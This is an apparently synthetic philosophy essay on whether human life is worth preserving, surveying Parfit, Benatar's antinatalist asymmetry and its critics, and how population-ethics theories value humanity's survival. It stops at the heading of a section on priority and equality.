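# Is human life worth preserving? How values shape views on humanity's survival

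## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Whether human life is worth preserving is a question about value, namely whether the lives people have now, or can expect their descendants to have, are good enough that humanity's survival matters. Philosophers study it within population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people, and within a newer literature on the ethics of human extinction. Economists, psychologists and pollsters have contributed measurements and surveys. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that a catastrophe that killed billions of people would be horrific, but they disagree about whether humanity's end would be bad for any other reason, and if so, how much worse that would make it.

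In *Reasons and Persons*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent, a prediction psychologists have since tested. He himself thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

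If only deaths count, the first step is the larger one, as Parfit expected others to say. With about 8 billion people alive, the smaller war kills 7.92 billion and the larger war kills another 80 million, so the first step is 99 times the second. Counting the lost future reverses the order, because the smaller war leaves 80 million people who can have descendants and the larger war leaves none. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's figure of 500 trillion people who could yet live on Earth if humanity lasts another 10 million years, which is 62,500 times the present population. Torres calls the process of dying out Going Extinct and the state that follows Being Extinct. Someone who counts only Going Extinct judges a catastrophe by the number of dead, while someone who also counts Being Extinct thinks it becomes much worse when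 the last person dies.

Parfit pointed out that two very different groups would share his answer. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would regret the lost happiness, while others, who see little value in the mere sum, would regret losing the arts, the sciences and the progress towards a just world that future centuries could have brought. Both groups rely on the fact that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for another billion years.

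They also rely on two assumptions. One is that the survivors of the smaller war would recover. If they never did, most of the loss would come with the first step. The other is that the future is worth having. If it held more misery than good, the last step would still kill 80 million people, but the absence of people afterwards would be no loss.

### Four questions

Discussions of that second assumption tend to treat several questions as one: whether lives are good for the people who live them, whether humanity's end would be bad, what people say they would accept, and what some people have tried to bring about.

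The first concerns wellbeing, which in philosophy means whatever is good *for* the person living the life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from moral value with the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good, and good for the recipients, but it may or may not be good for the giver.

Someone can think most human lives are worth living without thinking it would be bad if humanity died out. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagined that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years by a method that leaves them unable to have children. Eventually they all die and human history ends, though nobody has killed anyone. Some pessimists would not call this bad, because they think most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to inflict them on others. Some optimists would also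 not call it bad, even though they think most lives are well worth living. They hold that an outcome cannot be worse if it is worse for no one, and that it cannot be worse for people who never exist.

Parfit thought this principle was deeply mistaken, though not obviously so. Suppose Clare can conceive a child now who will die at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Conceiving now would not be worse for anyone, because the first child would otherwise never have existed. Most people still think it would be the worse choice. The case counts against the principle, but it does not show that more people would be better than fewer, since one child is born either way.

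Deciding that human lives are not good does not settle whether humanity should survive, either. According to Fanciullo, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that there are reasons to prevent extinction besides the goodness of future lives. Someone who took that view could regret humanity's end while doubting that the ordinary life is good for the person who lives it. But Fanciullo notes that one defender of humanity's value for its own sake concedes that very bad lives could override that value. Nonhuman lives are also at stake. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, counts every being whose interests matter morally, including other animals.

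Calling extinction bad also means comparing it with an alternative. Mogensen compares histories that share the actual past and differ in whether humans die out by some date, so he leaves aside whether it would have been better if life had never begun. To show which alternative matters, he borrows a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which a young woman steps off the kerb and a bus kills her. If we compared this with the bus maiming her and her dying some weeks later, her death would look like a small loss. The sensible comparison is with what would have happened if there had been no bus. In the same way, the alternative to a war that kills everyone is a world without that war. Parfit's comparison between killing 99 per cent of people and killing everyone has a narrower purpose, which is to isolate what the last deaths add.

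What people say they would accept is evidence about their attitudes, but people can give the same answer for different reasons. Torres imagines asking two people whether extinction by pandemic would be bad. Both say yes, one because of the suffering and the lives cut short, the other mainly because of everyone who would never be born. A survey that recorded only the yes would group them together, yet they would disagree about Parfit's thousand-year lives. Willingness to run a risk of extinction is just as hard to interpret, because a respondent may think the benefit is large, the risk is small or survival is unimportant.

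Attempts to end humanity show the motives of the people who make them, but they are not evidence that lives are bad. A person can also believe that the world would be better without humans and never try to bring that about.

### Lives worth continuing and lives worth starting

The phrase "a life worth living" covers two judgements. A life is worth continuing if going on with it is better for the person than ending it. A life is worth starting if it is good enough that creating it is not a harm or a mistake. Parfit's example of the first judgement is someone who is dying in pain, has said his farewells and decides that lingering would be worse than dying. He can decide this by considering whether he wants what lies ahead, without any idea of what it is like to be dead. Parfit thought people could judge whole lives in a similar way, and that starting a life could be good for the person who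 lives it even though never existing would not have been worse for them.

Philosophers disagree about whether a life must meet the same standard to be worth starting as to be worth continuing. *In Defence of Genethical Parity* (Bayne, 2010) argues for a single standard, roughly that a life is worth starting or continuing if its goods outweigh its harms. David Benatar, a South African philosopher who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, sets a higher standard for starting a life. He gives the example of a missing limb. Most people do not think it makes a life worth ending, but most of those people, he says, think it better not to create someone who will lack a limb.

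Bayne grants the example some force but doubts that the intuition is as firm as it seems. People may be confusing the idea that a life is not worth starting with the idea that parents who could have had a child with better prospects should have had that child instead. Anyone who sets a higher standard for a life worth starting also has to say how high it should be. One proposal requires a normal opportunity for a good life, which could rule out the births of a large share of the world's children. Benatar accepts this sort of result. On his view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no lives are worth starting, even though many are worth continuing. David Heyd, at the other extreme, denies that coming into existence can harm or benefit anyone. Bayne responds with the case of a child whom someone deliberately creates for a short life of little but pain. It is hard to believe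 that the quality of that life has nothing to do with why creating the child is wrong.

The two bars matter to humanity's survival in different ways, because humanity lasts only if new lives keep starting. If every living person's life is worth continuing, that is a strong reason not to kill anyone, but it doesn't by itself give a reason for people to exist two hundred years from now.

### What makes a life go well

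To weigh goods against harms, we need an account of what the goods are. Philosophers usually sort these accounts into three groups, as Parfit did. According to hedonistic theories, what is best for someone is what gives them the most happiness. According to desire theories, it is what best fulfils their desires throughout their life. According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge or developing one's abilities, are good for people whether or not they want them.

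Much of the survey evidence measures life satisfaction, a person's own rating of their life as a whole, usually from 0 to 10. This measure doesn't obviously match any of the theories above, but the Happier Lives Institute, in *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2020), suggests reading it as a kind of desire theory, on which people are satisfied with their lives to the extent that they have what they want from life overall.

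The accounts have different implications for Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life without your knowing that you were in it. Suppose a woman who has always wanted to write a great novel plugs in and enjoys what seems to be a brilliant career. The hedonist has to say that her life has improved. The desire theorist would say that it has not, at least in this respect, because she wanted to write a novel and hasn't written one. Her life looks even worse on a list that includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, since she is deceived, alone and has done nothing. Yet if someone asked her from inside the machine to rate her life, she would presumably give it a ten. A person's rating of her life can therefore differ from the verdict of even the desire theory that fits such ratings best.

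Most people recoil from the machine, and many philosophers have taken that reaction to refute hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls such a quick dismissal unsound. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake, so hedonism itself may justify valuing them that way. Rival theories face objections too. Against desire theories, Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but leaves its users with a fierce craving for more every morning. Taking it would give a person many more satisfied desires without improving their life. Objective list theories can count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them.

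These disputes are less of a problem here than they might seem. Happiness and misery count for something on any plausible version of the three accounts, and someone happy, successful, wise and loved does well on all of them. The choice of account matters more for lives that have some of these goods but lack others. The Happier Lives Institute reports that a high income has a larger effect on life satisfaction than on how happy people feel from moment to moment, so the same rise in wealth can look like a larger or smaller improvement in human life, depending on the account.

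### The ways humanity could end

Extinction by killing would cut short the lives of everyone alive and prevent all later lives. Extinction because people stopped having children need not cut anyone's life short, so it is a better test of whether extinction is bad for reasons other than the deaths it causes. It matters that people stop voluntarily, because a virus that sterilised everyone would thwart many people's hopes, which would be bad for them even if future generations didn't matter.

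Extinction differs from a collapse that leaves survivors, however many people the collapse kills. But if humanity never recovers, a collapse may forfeit much of the same future as extinction would. The term "existential risk" covers both outcomes, since Nick Bostrom's definition, which Mogensen quotes, includes extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for desirable future development. The end of humanity also differs from the end of all sentient life, because an engineered pandemic that killed every human would probably spare most other animals.

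Replacement by successors is the hardest case to classify. Mogensen describes a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers, derived long before from scans of human beings and psychologically much like them. Many people would not equate this with extinction. Someone who wants to conserve humanity because they value it as it is may count radically alien descendants as outsiders. Someone who cares mainly about which values govern the future can accept very strange descendants, provided they became strange for the right reasons. Torres argues that if "human" means *Homo sapiens*, people who hope a posthuman species will take over favour human extinction, even if they say they oppose it. This disagreement is partly about what "human" means, but two people who both tell a pollster that humanity must survive may want incompatible futures.

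### Good outcomes and permissible acts

A theory of value, or axiology, is an account of which outcomes are better than others. It does not by itself determine what people may do. Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends on outcomes alone. Mogensen makes the weaker assumption that the value of outcomes has some bearing on what people ought to do, which allows other things to matter too.

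An act can make things go worse without being wrong. David Boonin, whose work Parfit discusses, thinks this is true of some choices that bring worse-off people into existence in place of better-off ones. He compares them with keeping a small sum of money that could have saved a distant child, which most people would not call wrong even though giving the money would have been better. Parfit replied that it is wrong to make things go much worse when some alternative would harm nobody, violate nobody's rights and have no other moral flaw. The disagreement also applies to people who choose to have no children. Even if humanity's end would be a great loss, we would need a further argument to show that any of them has a duty to prevent it.

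Someone can also hold the pro-extinction view, that it would be better if humanity ceased to exist, and consistently regard killing as murder and forced sterilisation as an atrocity. Antinatalism is the view that having children is morally wrong. It is a claim about acts, so a person might accept it because no child can consent to being born and still think the disappearance of humanity a sad outcome.

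### What each kind of evidence can establish

Philosophical argument can show which beliefs are consistent and what unwelcome conclusions a principle leads to in hard cases, but it cannot show how many people are miserable. Formal models are used to derive conclusions from assumed values and probabilities, such as how much extinction risk a given improvement in life would justify, so a reader who rejects the assumptions can reject the conclusions. Measurements of wellbeing record how people feel and how they rate their lives. By themselves, they do not locate the neutral point, the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person, and they are even less able to show which lives are worth starting.

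Experiments vary a scenario or its wording, so they can reveal some of the reasons behind a judgement. Opinion surveys are better at showing how common a view is in a given population at a given time. Documented cases prove that particular people have accepted or sought humanity's end, and sometimes show how close they came to having the means, but a handful of cases is weak evidence of how many others would do the same.

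## Arguments about whether human lives are good

Pessimism about human life became a philosophical system in nineteenth-century Germany. In *The World as Will and Representation* (1818), Arthur Schopenhauer argued that every desire begins in a lack, so wanting something is already a form of suffering. Satisfying the desire only removes the lack, and then boredom sets in until another desire arrives. If pleasure is only relief from pain, no amount of it can make a life good on balance. Schopenhauer also suggested that anyone who believes pleasure outweighs pain in the world should compare the feelings of an animal eating another with those of its prey. Mogensen quotes his view that it would have been much better if the sun had produced as little life on the earth as on the moon.

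Eduard von Hartmann, in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), thought this theory of pleasure went too far, since people can enjoy art and science without first suffering from the lack of them. But he examined the main sources of happiness, including health, love, friendship and ambition, and still concluded that pain exceeds pleasure overall. He thought people miss this because they pass through a series of illusions, expecting happiness first in this life, then after death, and finally through future progress.

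Hartmann's concession damages Schopenhauer's argument, which fails if any pleasure is more than relief. But Hartmann's own conclusion depends on weighing pleasures against pains, which he had no way to measure, and a reader who finds love worth its troubles will weigh them differently. David Benatar, whose work is the most developed modern case for pessimism, uses both kinds of argument. One is meant to work however happy people are, and the other depends on what their lives are like.

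### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar compares a world in which a person exists with one in which that person never exists.

| | The person exists | The person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Few people would dispute the middle column. In the right-hand column, the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, and the absence of pleasure is not bad unless it deprives somebody. Benatar (2012) explains in *Every Conceivable Harm* that he regards these absences as neutral in themselves and that his labels for them are comparative. "Good" means better than the pain in the same row, and "not bad" means no worse than the pleasure in the same row. He bases both comparisons on the interests of the person who exists in only one of the two worlds.

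Never existing has an advantage in the first row, but existing has none in the second, because nobody exists to be deprived of the missing pleasure. Benatar concludes that never existing is better, and that coming into existence is therefore always a harm, however much pleasure the life contains. In the book he accepts that even a life that was blissful except for a single pinprick would be worse than no life.

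Benatar supports the asymmetry by arguing that it best explains four judgements that most people already accept. First, we have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy. Second, it is odd to have a child for that child's own sake, but not odd to refrain from having one because the child would suffer. Third, parents of a suffering child may regret, for the child's sake, having had it, but nobody can regret for a child's sake having failed to create a happy one. Fourth, we are sad about suffering in distant places, but not about the happy people missing from uninhabited islands.

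### From the table to the conclusion

Even if the table is right, it doesn't follow that existing is worse overall. Benatar infers that it is because he counts existing as worse in one respect and neutral in another. This inference depends on what philosophers call the decomposition principle, according to which a bad thing plus a neutral thing always adds up to a bad thing, much as a negative number plus zero is negative. Mogensen argues that Benatar's own commitments give him reason to reject this principle.

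Mogensen's example concerns Csaba, who might live through two periods of time. Positive numbers stand for happiness and negative numbers for suffering.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Csaba never exists | none | none |
| Mild life | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed life | 5 | −1 |

The mixed life contains some suffering, so Benatar has to say that it is worse for Csaba than never existing. The mild life contains only faint pleasure and no suffering. Benatar has said that such lives are neither a harm nor a benefit, and that we should be indifferent between living one and never existing. But compared with the mild life, the mixed life gives Csaba four more units in the first period and two fewer in the second, so it seems better for him.

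These three judgements are inconsistent. If never existing were better than the mixed life, and the mixed life is better than the mild one, then never existing would also be better than the mild life, which Benatar denies. So never existing cannot be better than the mixed life, even though the mixed life contains pain and, according to the table, its pleasures are no advantage over never existing. Campbell Brown also derives a verdict he finds dubious from Benatar's indifference about painless lives.

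Benatar could escape this argument by denying that the mixed life is better than the mild one. He would then have to hold that it is never worth undergoing pain for the sake of greater happiness at another time, which would rule out ordinary choices such as having painful dental work. He doesn't seem to want to hold this. In a reply to the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, he allows that balancing harms against benefits may be reasonable within a life, and suggests that avoiding harm might take priority only when we create one. But if he applies one standard between lives and another between a life and its absence, he has to explain how never existing can be better than the mixed life, and the mixed life better than the mild one, when never existing is not better than the mild life. Dropping his indifference between the mild life and never existing would not help. If the mild life were better,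 pleasure would be an advantage after all, and if it were worse, it would be worse without containing anything bad.

Jeff McMahan has drawn a distinction that helps explain why the principle fails. The good things in a possible life might give us no reason to create it but still cancel the bad things in it. On this view, a child's future happiness is no reason to have the child, but it counts when we ask whether the child's pains make the life a harm. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, also accepts an asymmetry but denies that it justifies Benatar's conclusion. Someone can therefore accept all four cells of the table without concluding that coming into existence is always a harm, though none of this proves that existence benefits anyone.

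### Whether the asymmetry is true

Other critics dispute the table's entries. In *Critical Study*, a review of Benatar's book, Harman (2009) suspected that the word "good" is ambiguous. When we say that the absence of pain from an empty planet is good, we may mean that it is good impersonally, as a fact about the world. Benatar needs it to be good *for* the person who would have suffered, since he wants to show that creating someone harms that person. Benatar told Harman that he intends the whole table to be about the interests of the person who might have existed. Harman replied that the two rows should then be treated alike. If the absence of pain is good for someone who never exists because the pain would have been bad for them, it seems that the absence of pleasure is bad for them because the pleasure would have been good.

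Bradley (2010) makes an even simpler objection in *Benatar and the Logic of Betterness*. If pleasure is good and its absence is not, then pleasure must be better than its absence because of what "good" and "better" mean. Bradley takes two standard definitions. On one, a state of affairs is good if it is better than its own absence. On the other, it is good if it is better than some indifferent state, and proponents of this definition derive from it the theorem that anything good is better than anything that is not good. Benatar's second row is inconsistent with both. Benatar could say that the absence of pleasure has no value, not even zero, when there is nobody to feel it. But then the absence of pain would have no value either when there is nobody to feel it, and the first row would fail. He could say instead that pleasure and its absence are incomparable, but Bradley sees no reason why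 this should be true of pleasure and false of pain, other than that Benatar's argument requires it.

Benatar answers this in his response to Skott Brill, who also objected to his use of "good". Saying that pleasure is good could mean that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure, or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. Benatar accepts only the first. Against the second, he imagines creatures called shmersons, who would get enormous pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears. Shmersons don't exist, and he argues that it would be bizarre to think the world is worse for lacking their pleasure.

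The shmersons do make it easier to believe that an unfelt pleasure is no loss, but one can tell the same story about pain. One can imagine creatures who would find it agonising to put their fingers in their ears. Some people will say that the world is better because these creatures do not exist. But if pleasure matters only because it is good for those who have it, then presumably pain matters only because it is bad for those who have it, and nobody is better off because these creatures do not exist. The distinction between the two readings of "good" therefore does not justify treating pain and pleasure differently, and Benatar has to fall back on the four judgements that the asymmetry is supposed to explain.

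So a good deal depends on whether something else explains them as well. Weinberg proposes that we have obligations only to people who do or will exist. If we create a miserable child, we have wronged someone, but if we fail to create a happy child, there is no one we have wronged. Hauskeller (2022), in *Anti-natalism, Pollyannaism, and Asymmetry*, gives a similar explanation and concludes that having children is neither required nor forbidden. Benatar objects that Weinberg considers only what happens when someone *breaks* each supposed duty. If we ask instead what happens when someone *keeps* it, the result is reversed, because creating the happy child benefits someone who exists, while not creating the miserable child leaves no one to benefit. Someone who looks only at breaches assumes, without explaining why, that harms and benefits differ.

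He makes a similar complaint about David Boonin, who treats pain and pleasure symmetrically but adds the principle that it is wrong, other things being equal, to act so that there is an actual person for whom one has made things worse. This principle explains why we have a duty in one case and not in the other, but only the first of the four judgements is about duties. If the absence of a happy child is worse with reference to that child's interests, as Boonin's account implies, then it should not be odd to have a child, or to regret not having had one, for the child's sake.

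Benatar is right that his critics need a difference between harm and benefit somewhere, but they need not adopt his. Harman thinks that our reasons to avoid causing suffering are strong and our reasons to cause good experiences much weaker. When we refrain from creating someone who would have suffered horribly, we have acted rightly and avoided something bad, and we may mistake this for something good about the resulting world. On her account, pleasure counts for less than pain but still counts. Boonin's imagined "Lucky Child", with a million units of pleasure and a hundred of pain, could then have a life worth starting even if we gave each unit of pain a thousand times the weight. Harman's view fits poorly with the judgement that it is odd to have a child for the child's sake, since it implies that we have at least a weak reason to do so. Some people may decide to give up that judgement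 rather than Harman's view.

Benatar warns that giving priority to preventing harm would also lead to antinatalism, because human lives contain so much harm. Whether he is right depends on what human lives are like. The asymmetry cannot settle that, and Benatar himself regards it as insufficient for antinatalism because it does not show how great the harm of coming into existence is. Magnusson (2019), in *How to Reject Benatar's Asymmetry Argument*, goes further and holds that Benatar's case for antinatalism rests entirely on his argument about the quality of life.

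### The argument from quality of life

Benatar's second argument begins with reasons to doubt most people's judgment that their lives are good. People tend to be optimistic, remembering good experiences more readily than bad ones and expecting too much of the future, a tendency he and some psychologists call Pollyannaism. They also adapt to misfortune, so their view of their lives worsens at first but then returns to near its old level, even if nothing has improved. And they judge their lives by comparing them with other people's, so they hardly notice evils that everyone shares.

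Benatar then describes what they overlook. We spend part of each day hungry, thirsty, tired or uncomfortable. Most lives also contain serious illness, bereavement or some other grave misfortune, and all of them end in death. In *The Human Predicament* (2017), he adds that chronic pain exists but chronic pleasure does not, and that an injury suffered in a second can take years to heal. His final argument is meant to persuade people who reject the rest. Anyone who has a child exposes that child to the risk of a terrible life, which Benatar compares to playing Russian roulette with the gun pointed at someone else.

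Brooke Alan Trisel objects that much of the psychological evidence of bias comes from American undergraduates, and that some studies of Japanese people did not find the usual optimism about the future. Benatar replies that the psychologists Margaret Matlin and David Stang reported the same tendency to recall pleasant events among groups as different as children and mill workers. People without the usual optimism, as in the Japanese studies, may still misremember the past or adapt to their misfortunes. This seems a fair defence of the claim that the biases are widespread, but it leaves open how large they are.

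#### Whether people can be wrong about their own lives

Saul Smilansky, who defends the view that life is usually good, gives great weight to people's reports of their own happiness. If you sincerely report that you are in pain, nobody can correct you, and he thinks happiness is similar. Benatar accepts this for a pleasure you are feeling now, but not for how well your life is going overall. If achievement matters, the woman in Nozick's experience machine who thinks she has written a great novel could be mistaken about how well her life is going. Even a hedonist can allow for mistakes, since a person who knows exactly how she feels today may misremember most of the last thirty years.

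Hauskeller thinks Benatar has not justified the assumption that people can feel their lives are worth living and be wrong. This seems too strong as an objection to the possibility of error, but it has more force when we ask what counts as a correction. Someone who loses the use of her legs may be as cheerful as before within a few years. Benatar treats her recovered rating of her life as a distortion. But if wellbeing is a matter of how she feels, and she does feel as good as before, then her life has recovered and her rating is accurate. The rating may be too high if wellbeing includes the things she can no longer do. We cannot use the psychology of adaptation to decide between these views, because they differ over what makes a life go well.

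Adaptation and comparison can also make people too gloomy about their lives, because a person can get used to good fortune or compare herself with luckier neighbours. Benatar acknowledges that only Pollyannaism consistently raises people's ratings of their lives. He says adaptation and comparison start from an optimistic baseline, so at worst they reduce that optimism without cancelling it.

#### A bad life or a less good one

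Smilansky points out that people report more happiness in countries where one would expect them to be happier, which suggests that the reports track something real. Benatar answers that surveys could find the same differences between countries even if nearly everyone overestimated how good their life is. He illustrates this with a graph of two sloping lines, one for accurate reports and the other for reports that rise with real conditions but are too favourable throughout.

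The graph is a good answer to Smilansky, but it also shows that the biases prove little. If a woman rates her life at 8 out of 10 and optimism accounts for two of the points, the corrected rating is 6. Whether 6 is a bad life depends on where the neutral point lies, and we can't infer that from a two-point bias. To show that lives are bad, and not just less good than people think, Benatar needs either a very large bias or a high neutral point, and his evidence about optimism establishes neither. He himself observes, when discussing suicide, that people can overestimate a life that is still good enough to be worth continuing.

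The argument therefore depends mostly on the list of neglected harms, so it matters how bad those harms are. Harman doubts that being hungry or tired is usually bad, since these experiences are often neutral and sometimes pleasant. Her more serious objection is that some goods may be far more valuable than everyday discomforts are bad. Loving relationships and rewarding work could outweigh any number of such discomforts, and might make even a life with cancer at an early age well worth living. Harman also considers whether any pains are as bad as these goods are good. She is inclined to think not, though she mentions one possible case, which is knowing that one's own children are suffering horribly.

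That example is troubling, and Benatar could add others. But the disagreement is mostly about how to weigh the same facts. Benatar can suspect that optimists are biased in how they weigh them. However, if we distrust people's judgements of what love and friendship are worth, we have no obviously better judgements to use instead, and a pessimist's sense that the harms predominate is also a human judgement.

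Trisel cites a World Health Organization study in which 22 per cent of primary care patients had suffered persistent pain in the past year, and remarks that 78 per cent had not. Benatar responds that the study covers only a single year, and he is surely right that the chance of persistent pain over a lifetime must be much higher. He also thinks that almost nobody escapes every serious harm, if these include severe pain, assault, serious disease and early death. Yet a person can suffer one of these and still have a good life overall, so the risk of some serious harm is much greater than the risk of a life that is bad overall. The comparison with Russian roulette fits only the second risk. It has some force there because, as Benatar says, children have not chosen the risk, unlike people who take risks with their own lives.

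#### The standard of perfection

Benatar and Trisel disagree about what standard we should judge human lives by. Benatar thinks that we use human standards out of habit and lack of imagination. He prefers a more detached perspective, from which we can see how far short we fall of things that we already value. For example, we want to understand the world but understand little of it, and we want to live a long time but rarely reach a hundred. Trisel objects that a fair standard must be one that the laws of nature allow creatures to meet. Beyond that, he says, we have no way to choose among the many impossible standards. Benatar answers that perfection is not an arbitrary choice, because it is the highest standard.

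An argument that Harman reconstructs from Benatar's book has some merit. It begins with the common belief that it is wrong to create a child whose life would be much worse than normal. If everyone lived far better lives than ours, with few hardships, people would presumably think it wrong to create someone with a life like ours. What is normal seems to be an accident, so it is unclear why it should be the cut-off. David DeGrazia, on the other hand, defends judging human goods by a human-centred standard. By that standard, a friendship is not worthless just because some impossible being could have had a better one.

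The more serious problem, which Benatar's own analogy shows, is that measuring lives against perfection does not tell us how good a life must be to be worth starting. Trisel had accused him of inconsistency for judging existing lives against perfection while setting a lower threshold for them than for new lives. Benatar replied that a teacher can mark essays out of 100 and still set one threshold for a pass and another for a first-class mark. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but marking out of 100 does not determine the pass mark. An essay that gets 70 is good, even though it falls well short of perfection. Benatar suggests that only a perfect life would be worth starting, in the sense of not being a harm at all. To defend a pass mark of 100, he would need to explain why no amount of good can make up for any amount of bad, which brings us back to the asymmetry and the decomposition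 principle.

### Why Benatar does not recommend death

Benatar denies that his view of life implies we would be better off dead. The asymmetry doesn't support that conclusion, because the absence of pleasure is harmless only when it deprives nobody, and death deprives the person who dies of any good still to come. People who already exist also have an interest in continuing to exist, which a merely imperfect life does not defeat. In *The Human Predicament* he argues that death is also bad because it annihilates the person, which makes it part of what is wrong with the human condition and a poor remedy for it.

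McGregor and Sullivan-Bissett argue in *Better No Longer to Be* (2012) that anyone who accepts Benatar's arguments must accept that suicide is preferable to continued existence. They challenge his claim that death harms people, which the ancient philosopher Epicurus denied because the dead do not exist to suffer any loss. Benatar replies that he does not need to refute Epicurus. If his view leads to the conclusion about suicide only when combined with the Epicurean view, then his view alone does not imply it. He adds that if Epicurus were right, everyone would have to accept that killing people does not harm them, which is harder to believe than anything in his own book.

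This deals with the asymmetry argument, but Harman points out that the argument from quality of life is more vulnerable. Benatar says that our lives are very bad, not that they are slightly too bad to start but comfortably good enough to continue. He also doesn't think that the bad parts come early and the good parts late, so his reasons for calling a whole life awful would seem to apply equally to what is left of it. Harman does not think this second argument succeeds, but she concludes that if it did, most of us would be better off dead, at least as far as our own interests go.

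Benatar answers that the worst things in a life may be far in the future or already over, so someone can have good reason to carry on for now. He also says that the worse we think death is, the more suffering a life can contain and still be worth continuing. He adds that suicide inflicts terrible grief on other people. He believes suicide is rational more often than most people think, but not for most people most of the time. These replies are consistent, but they make a great deal depend on how bad it is to die. If death is only moderately bad, lives as awful as Benatar describes would often not be worth continuing. If he describes them as less awful, the second argument gives a weaker reason not to start them.

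Smilansky argues that the rarity of suicide is evidence that life is not so bad, and adds that people who find life unbearable can nearly always end it. Benatar thinks the evidence is weak, since evolution would have given us a strong attachment to life whether or not it was good for us. He calls the second point callous. In his view, ending one's life is an agonising decision even in desperate circumstances, and parents cannot excuse the risk of putting a child in such circumstances by pointing out that the child could choose to die.

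Killing other people is different because it would override their interest in continuing to live, which Benatar thinks is typically very strong once they exist. When he says it would be better if humanity became extinct, he means that people should die without being replaced, not that anyone should hasten their deaths.

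## What theories of value say about the end of humanity

The extinction that Benatar would welcome would not cut any lives short, so whether it would be better or worse than survival depends largely on the value of the lives that would never begin. People with different theories of value can disagree about this even if they agree on exactly how those lives would go.

Suppose that humanity can either end now, painlessly and by everyone's free choice, or last for one more generation of 100 people. On a scale of lifetime wellbeing where zero is neutral, 90 of them would have good lives (+5), eight would have lives barely worth living (+1), and two would have miserable lives (−10). The people already alive fare equally well either way.

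In the formulas below, *u* is a person's lifetime wellbeing, *n* is the number of people who ever live, and Σ is the sum over all those people.

| Theory | Value of an outcome | Difference the 100 lives make |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Σ*u* | 450 + 8 − 20 = +438 |
| Critical-level view, threshold 2 | Σ(*u* − 2) | 438 − 200 = +238 |
| Critical-level view, threshold 4.5 | Σ(*u* − 4.5) | 438 − 450 = −12 |
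| Average view | Σ*u* ÷ *n* | An improvement only if the average so far is below 4.38 |
| Counting only miserable lives | Σ*u* for lives below zero | −20 |
| Negative utilitarianism | Minus the sum of suffering in all lives | −20 or lower |

### Totals, thresholds and averages

On the total view, the two miserable people only slightly reduce a large gain. Mogensen points out that each additional good life counts for the same amount however many people already exist, which is why extinction looks so terrible on this view if the future is large. If Sagan's 500 trillion future people had the same mix of lives as the hundred in the example, their total wellbeing would be about 2.2 quadrillion units. Even if each of the 8 billion people now alive lost as much wellbeing by dying as a whole life at +5 contains, the total loss from their deaths would be only 40 billion units.

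Simple addition also implies that, however good the lives in a population are, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. In the example, 439 people at +1 would be better than the mixed hundred, and many philosophers find such results very hard to accept. One way to avoid them, which Mogensen credits to recent work by Thomas and Nebel, is to give each life two scores, one for higher goods such as understanding or artistic creation and one for ordinary pleasures and pains. We compare the ordinary totals only when the higher totals are equal. No number of faintly pleasant lives could then outweigh the higher goods, but neither could any number of lives made worse than nothing by ordinary pain, which may be just as hard to accept.

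Critical-level views deal with the repugnant conclusion by setting a threshold that a life must exceed before it makes the world better. With the threshold at 2, a life at +1 makes the world worse by one unit, and adding more such lives makes it worse still. John Broome, the British philosopher and economist, has also defended a threshold because it gives weight to longevity. One long life at 10 counts for 8, while two shorter lives at 5 each count for only 6 in total.

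A problem with these views is that their verdicts depend so much on where the threshold is. At 4.5, the ninety good lives add only half a unit each, or 45 in total, and the other ten subtract 57. Extinction would then be better, even though 98 of the 100 lives would have been worth living. A high threshold also produces what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls sadistic conclusions. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) gives these as one reason to reject such views. At 4.5, adding the eight people at +1 makes the world worse by 28 units, while adding one miserable person makes it worse by only 14.5. So if we had to do one or the other, we should create the miserable person. A lower threshold makes such results less common, but it also counts as good some populations whose lives are not much better than nothing. Even a modest threshold could count against humanity's survival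 if, as the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has suggested, many people's lives are only barely worth living.

A different problem with the average view is that it makes the value of future lives depend on the distant past. If 1,000 people had lived before, with an average of 3, the new generation would raise the average to about 3.13. If the average had been 5, the same generation would lower it to about 4.94. It is hard to see why the happiness of people long dead should affect whether to have children now. In Parfit's Hell Three case, most people have lives much worse than nothing, and their children would suffer slightly less than they do. On the average view, it would be better to have these children.

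Most population ethicists regard that as a decisive objection, but other people's intuitions are less clear. Mogensen and several colleagues asked non-philosophers to compare specific populations, and they tended to approve of adding miserable people when this raised the average. When the researchers put the question in the abstract, people disapproved mildly, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), where 4 meant neither good nor bad.

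Variable value theories are a compromise between the total and average views. They multiply average welfare by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly as the population grows, so they resemble the total view when few people have lived and the average view when many have. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas have shown that, when the unaffected population is large enough, average and variable value theories both behave roughly like a critical-level view whose threshold is that population's average welfare. If that average were negative, even adding some lives slightly worse than nothing would count as an improvement.

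### Priority and equality

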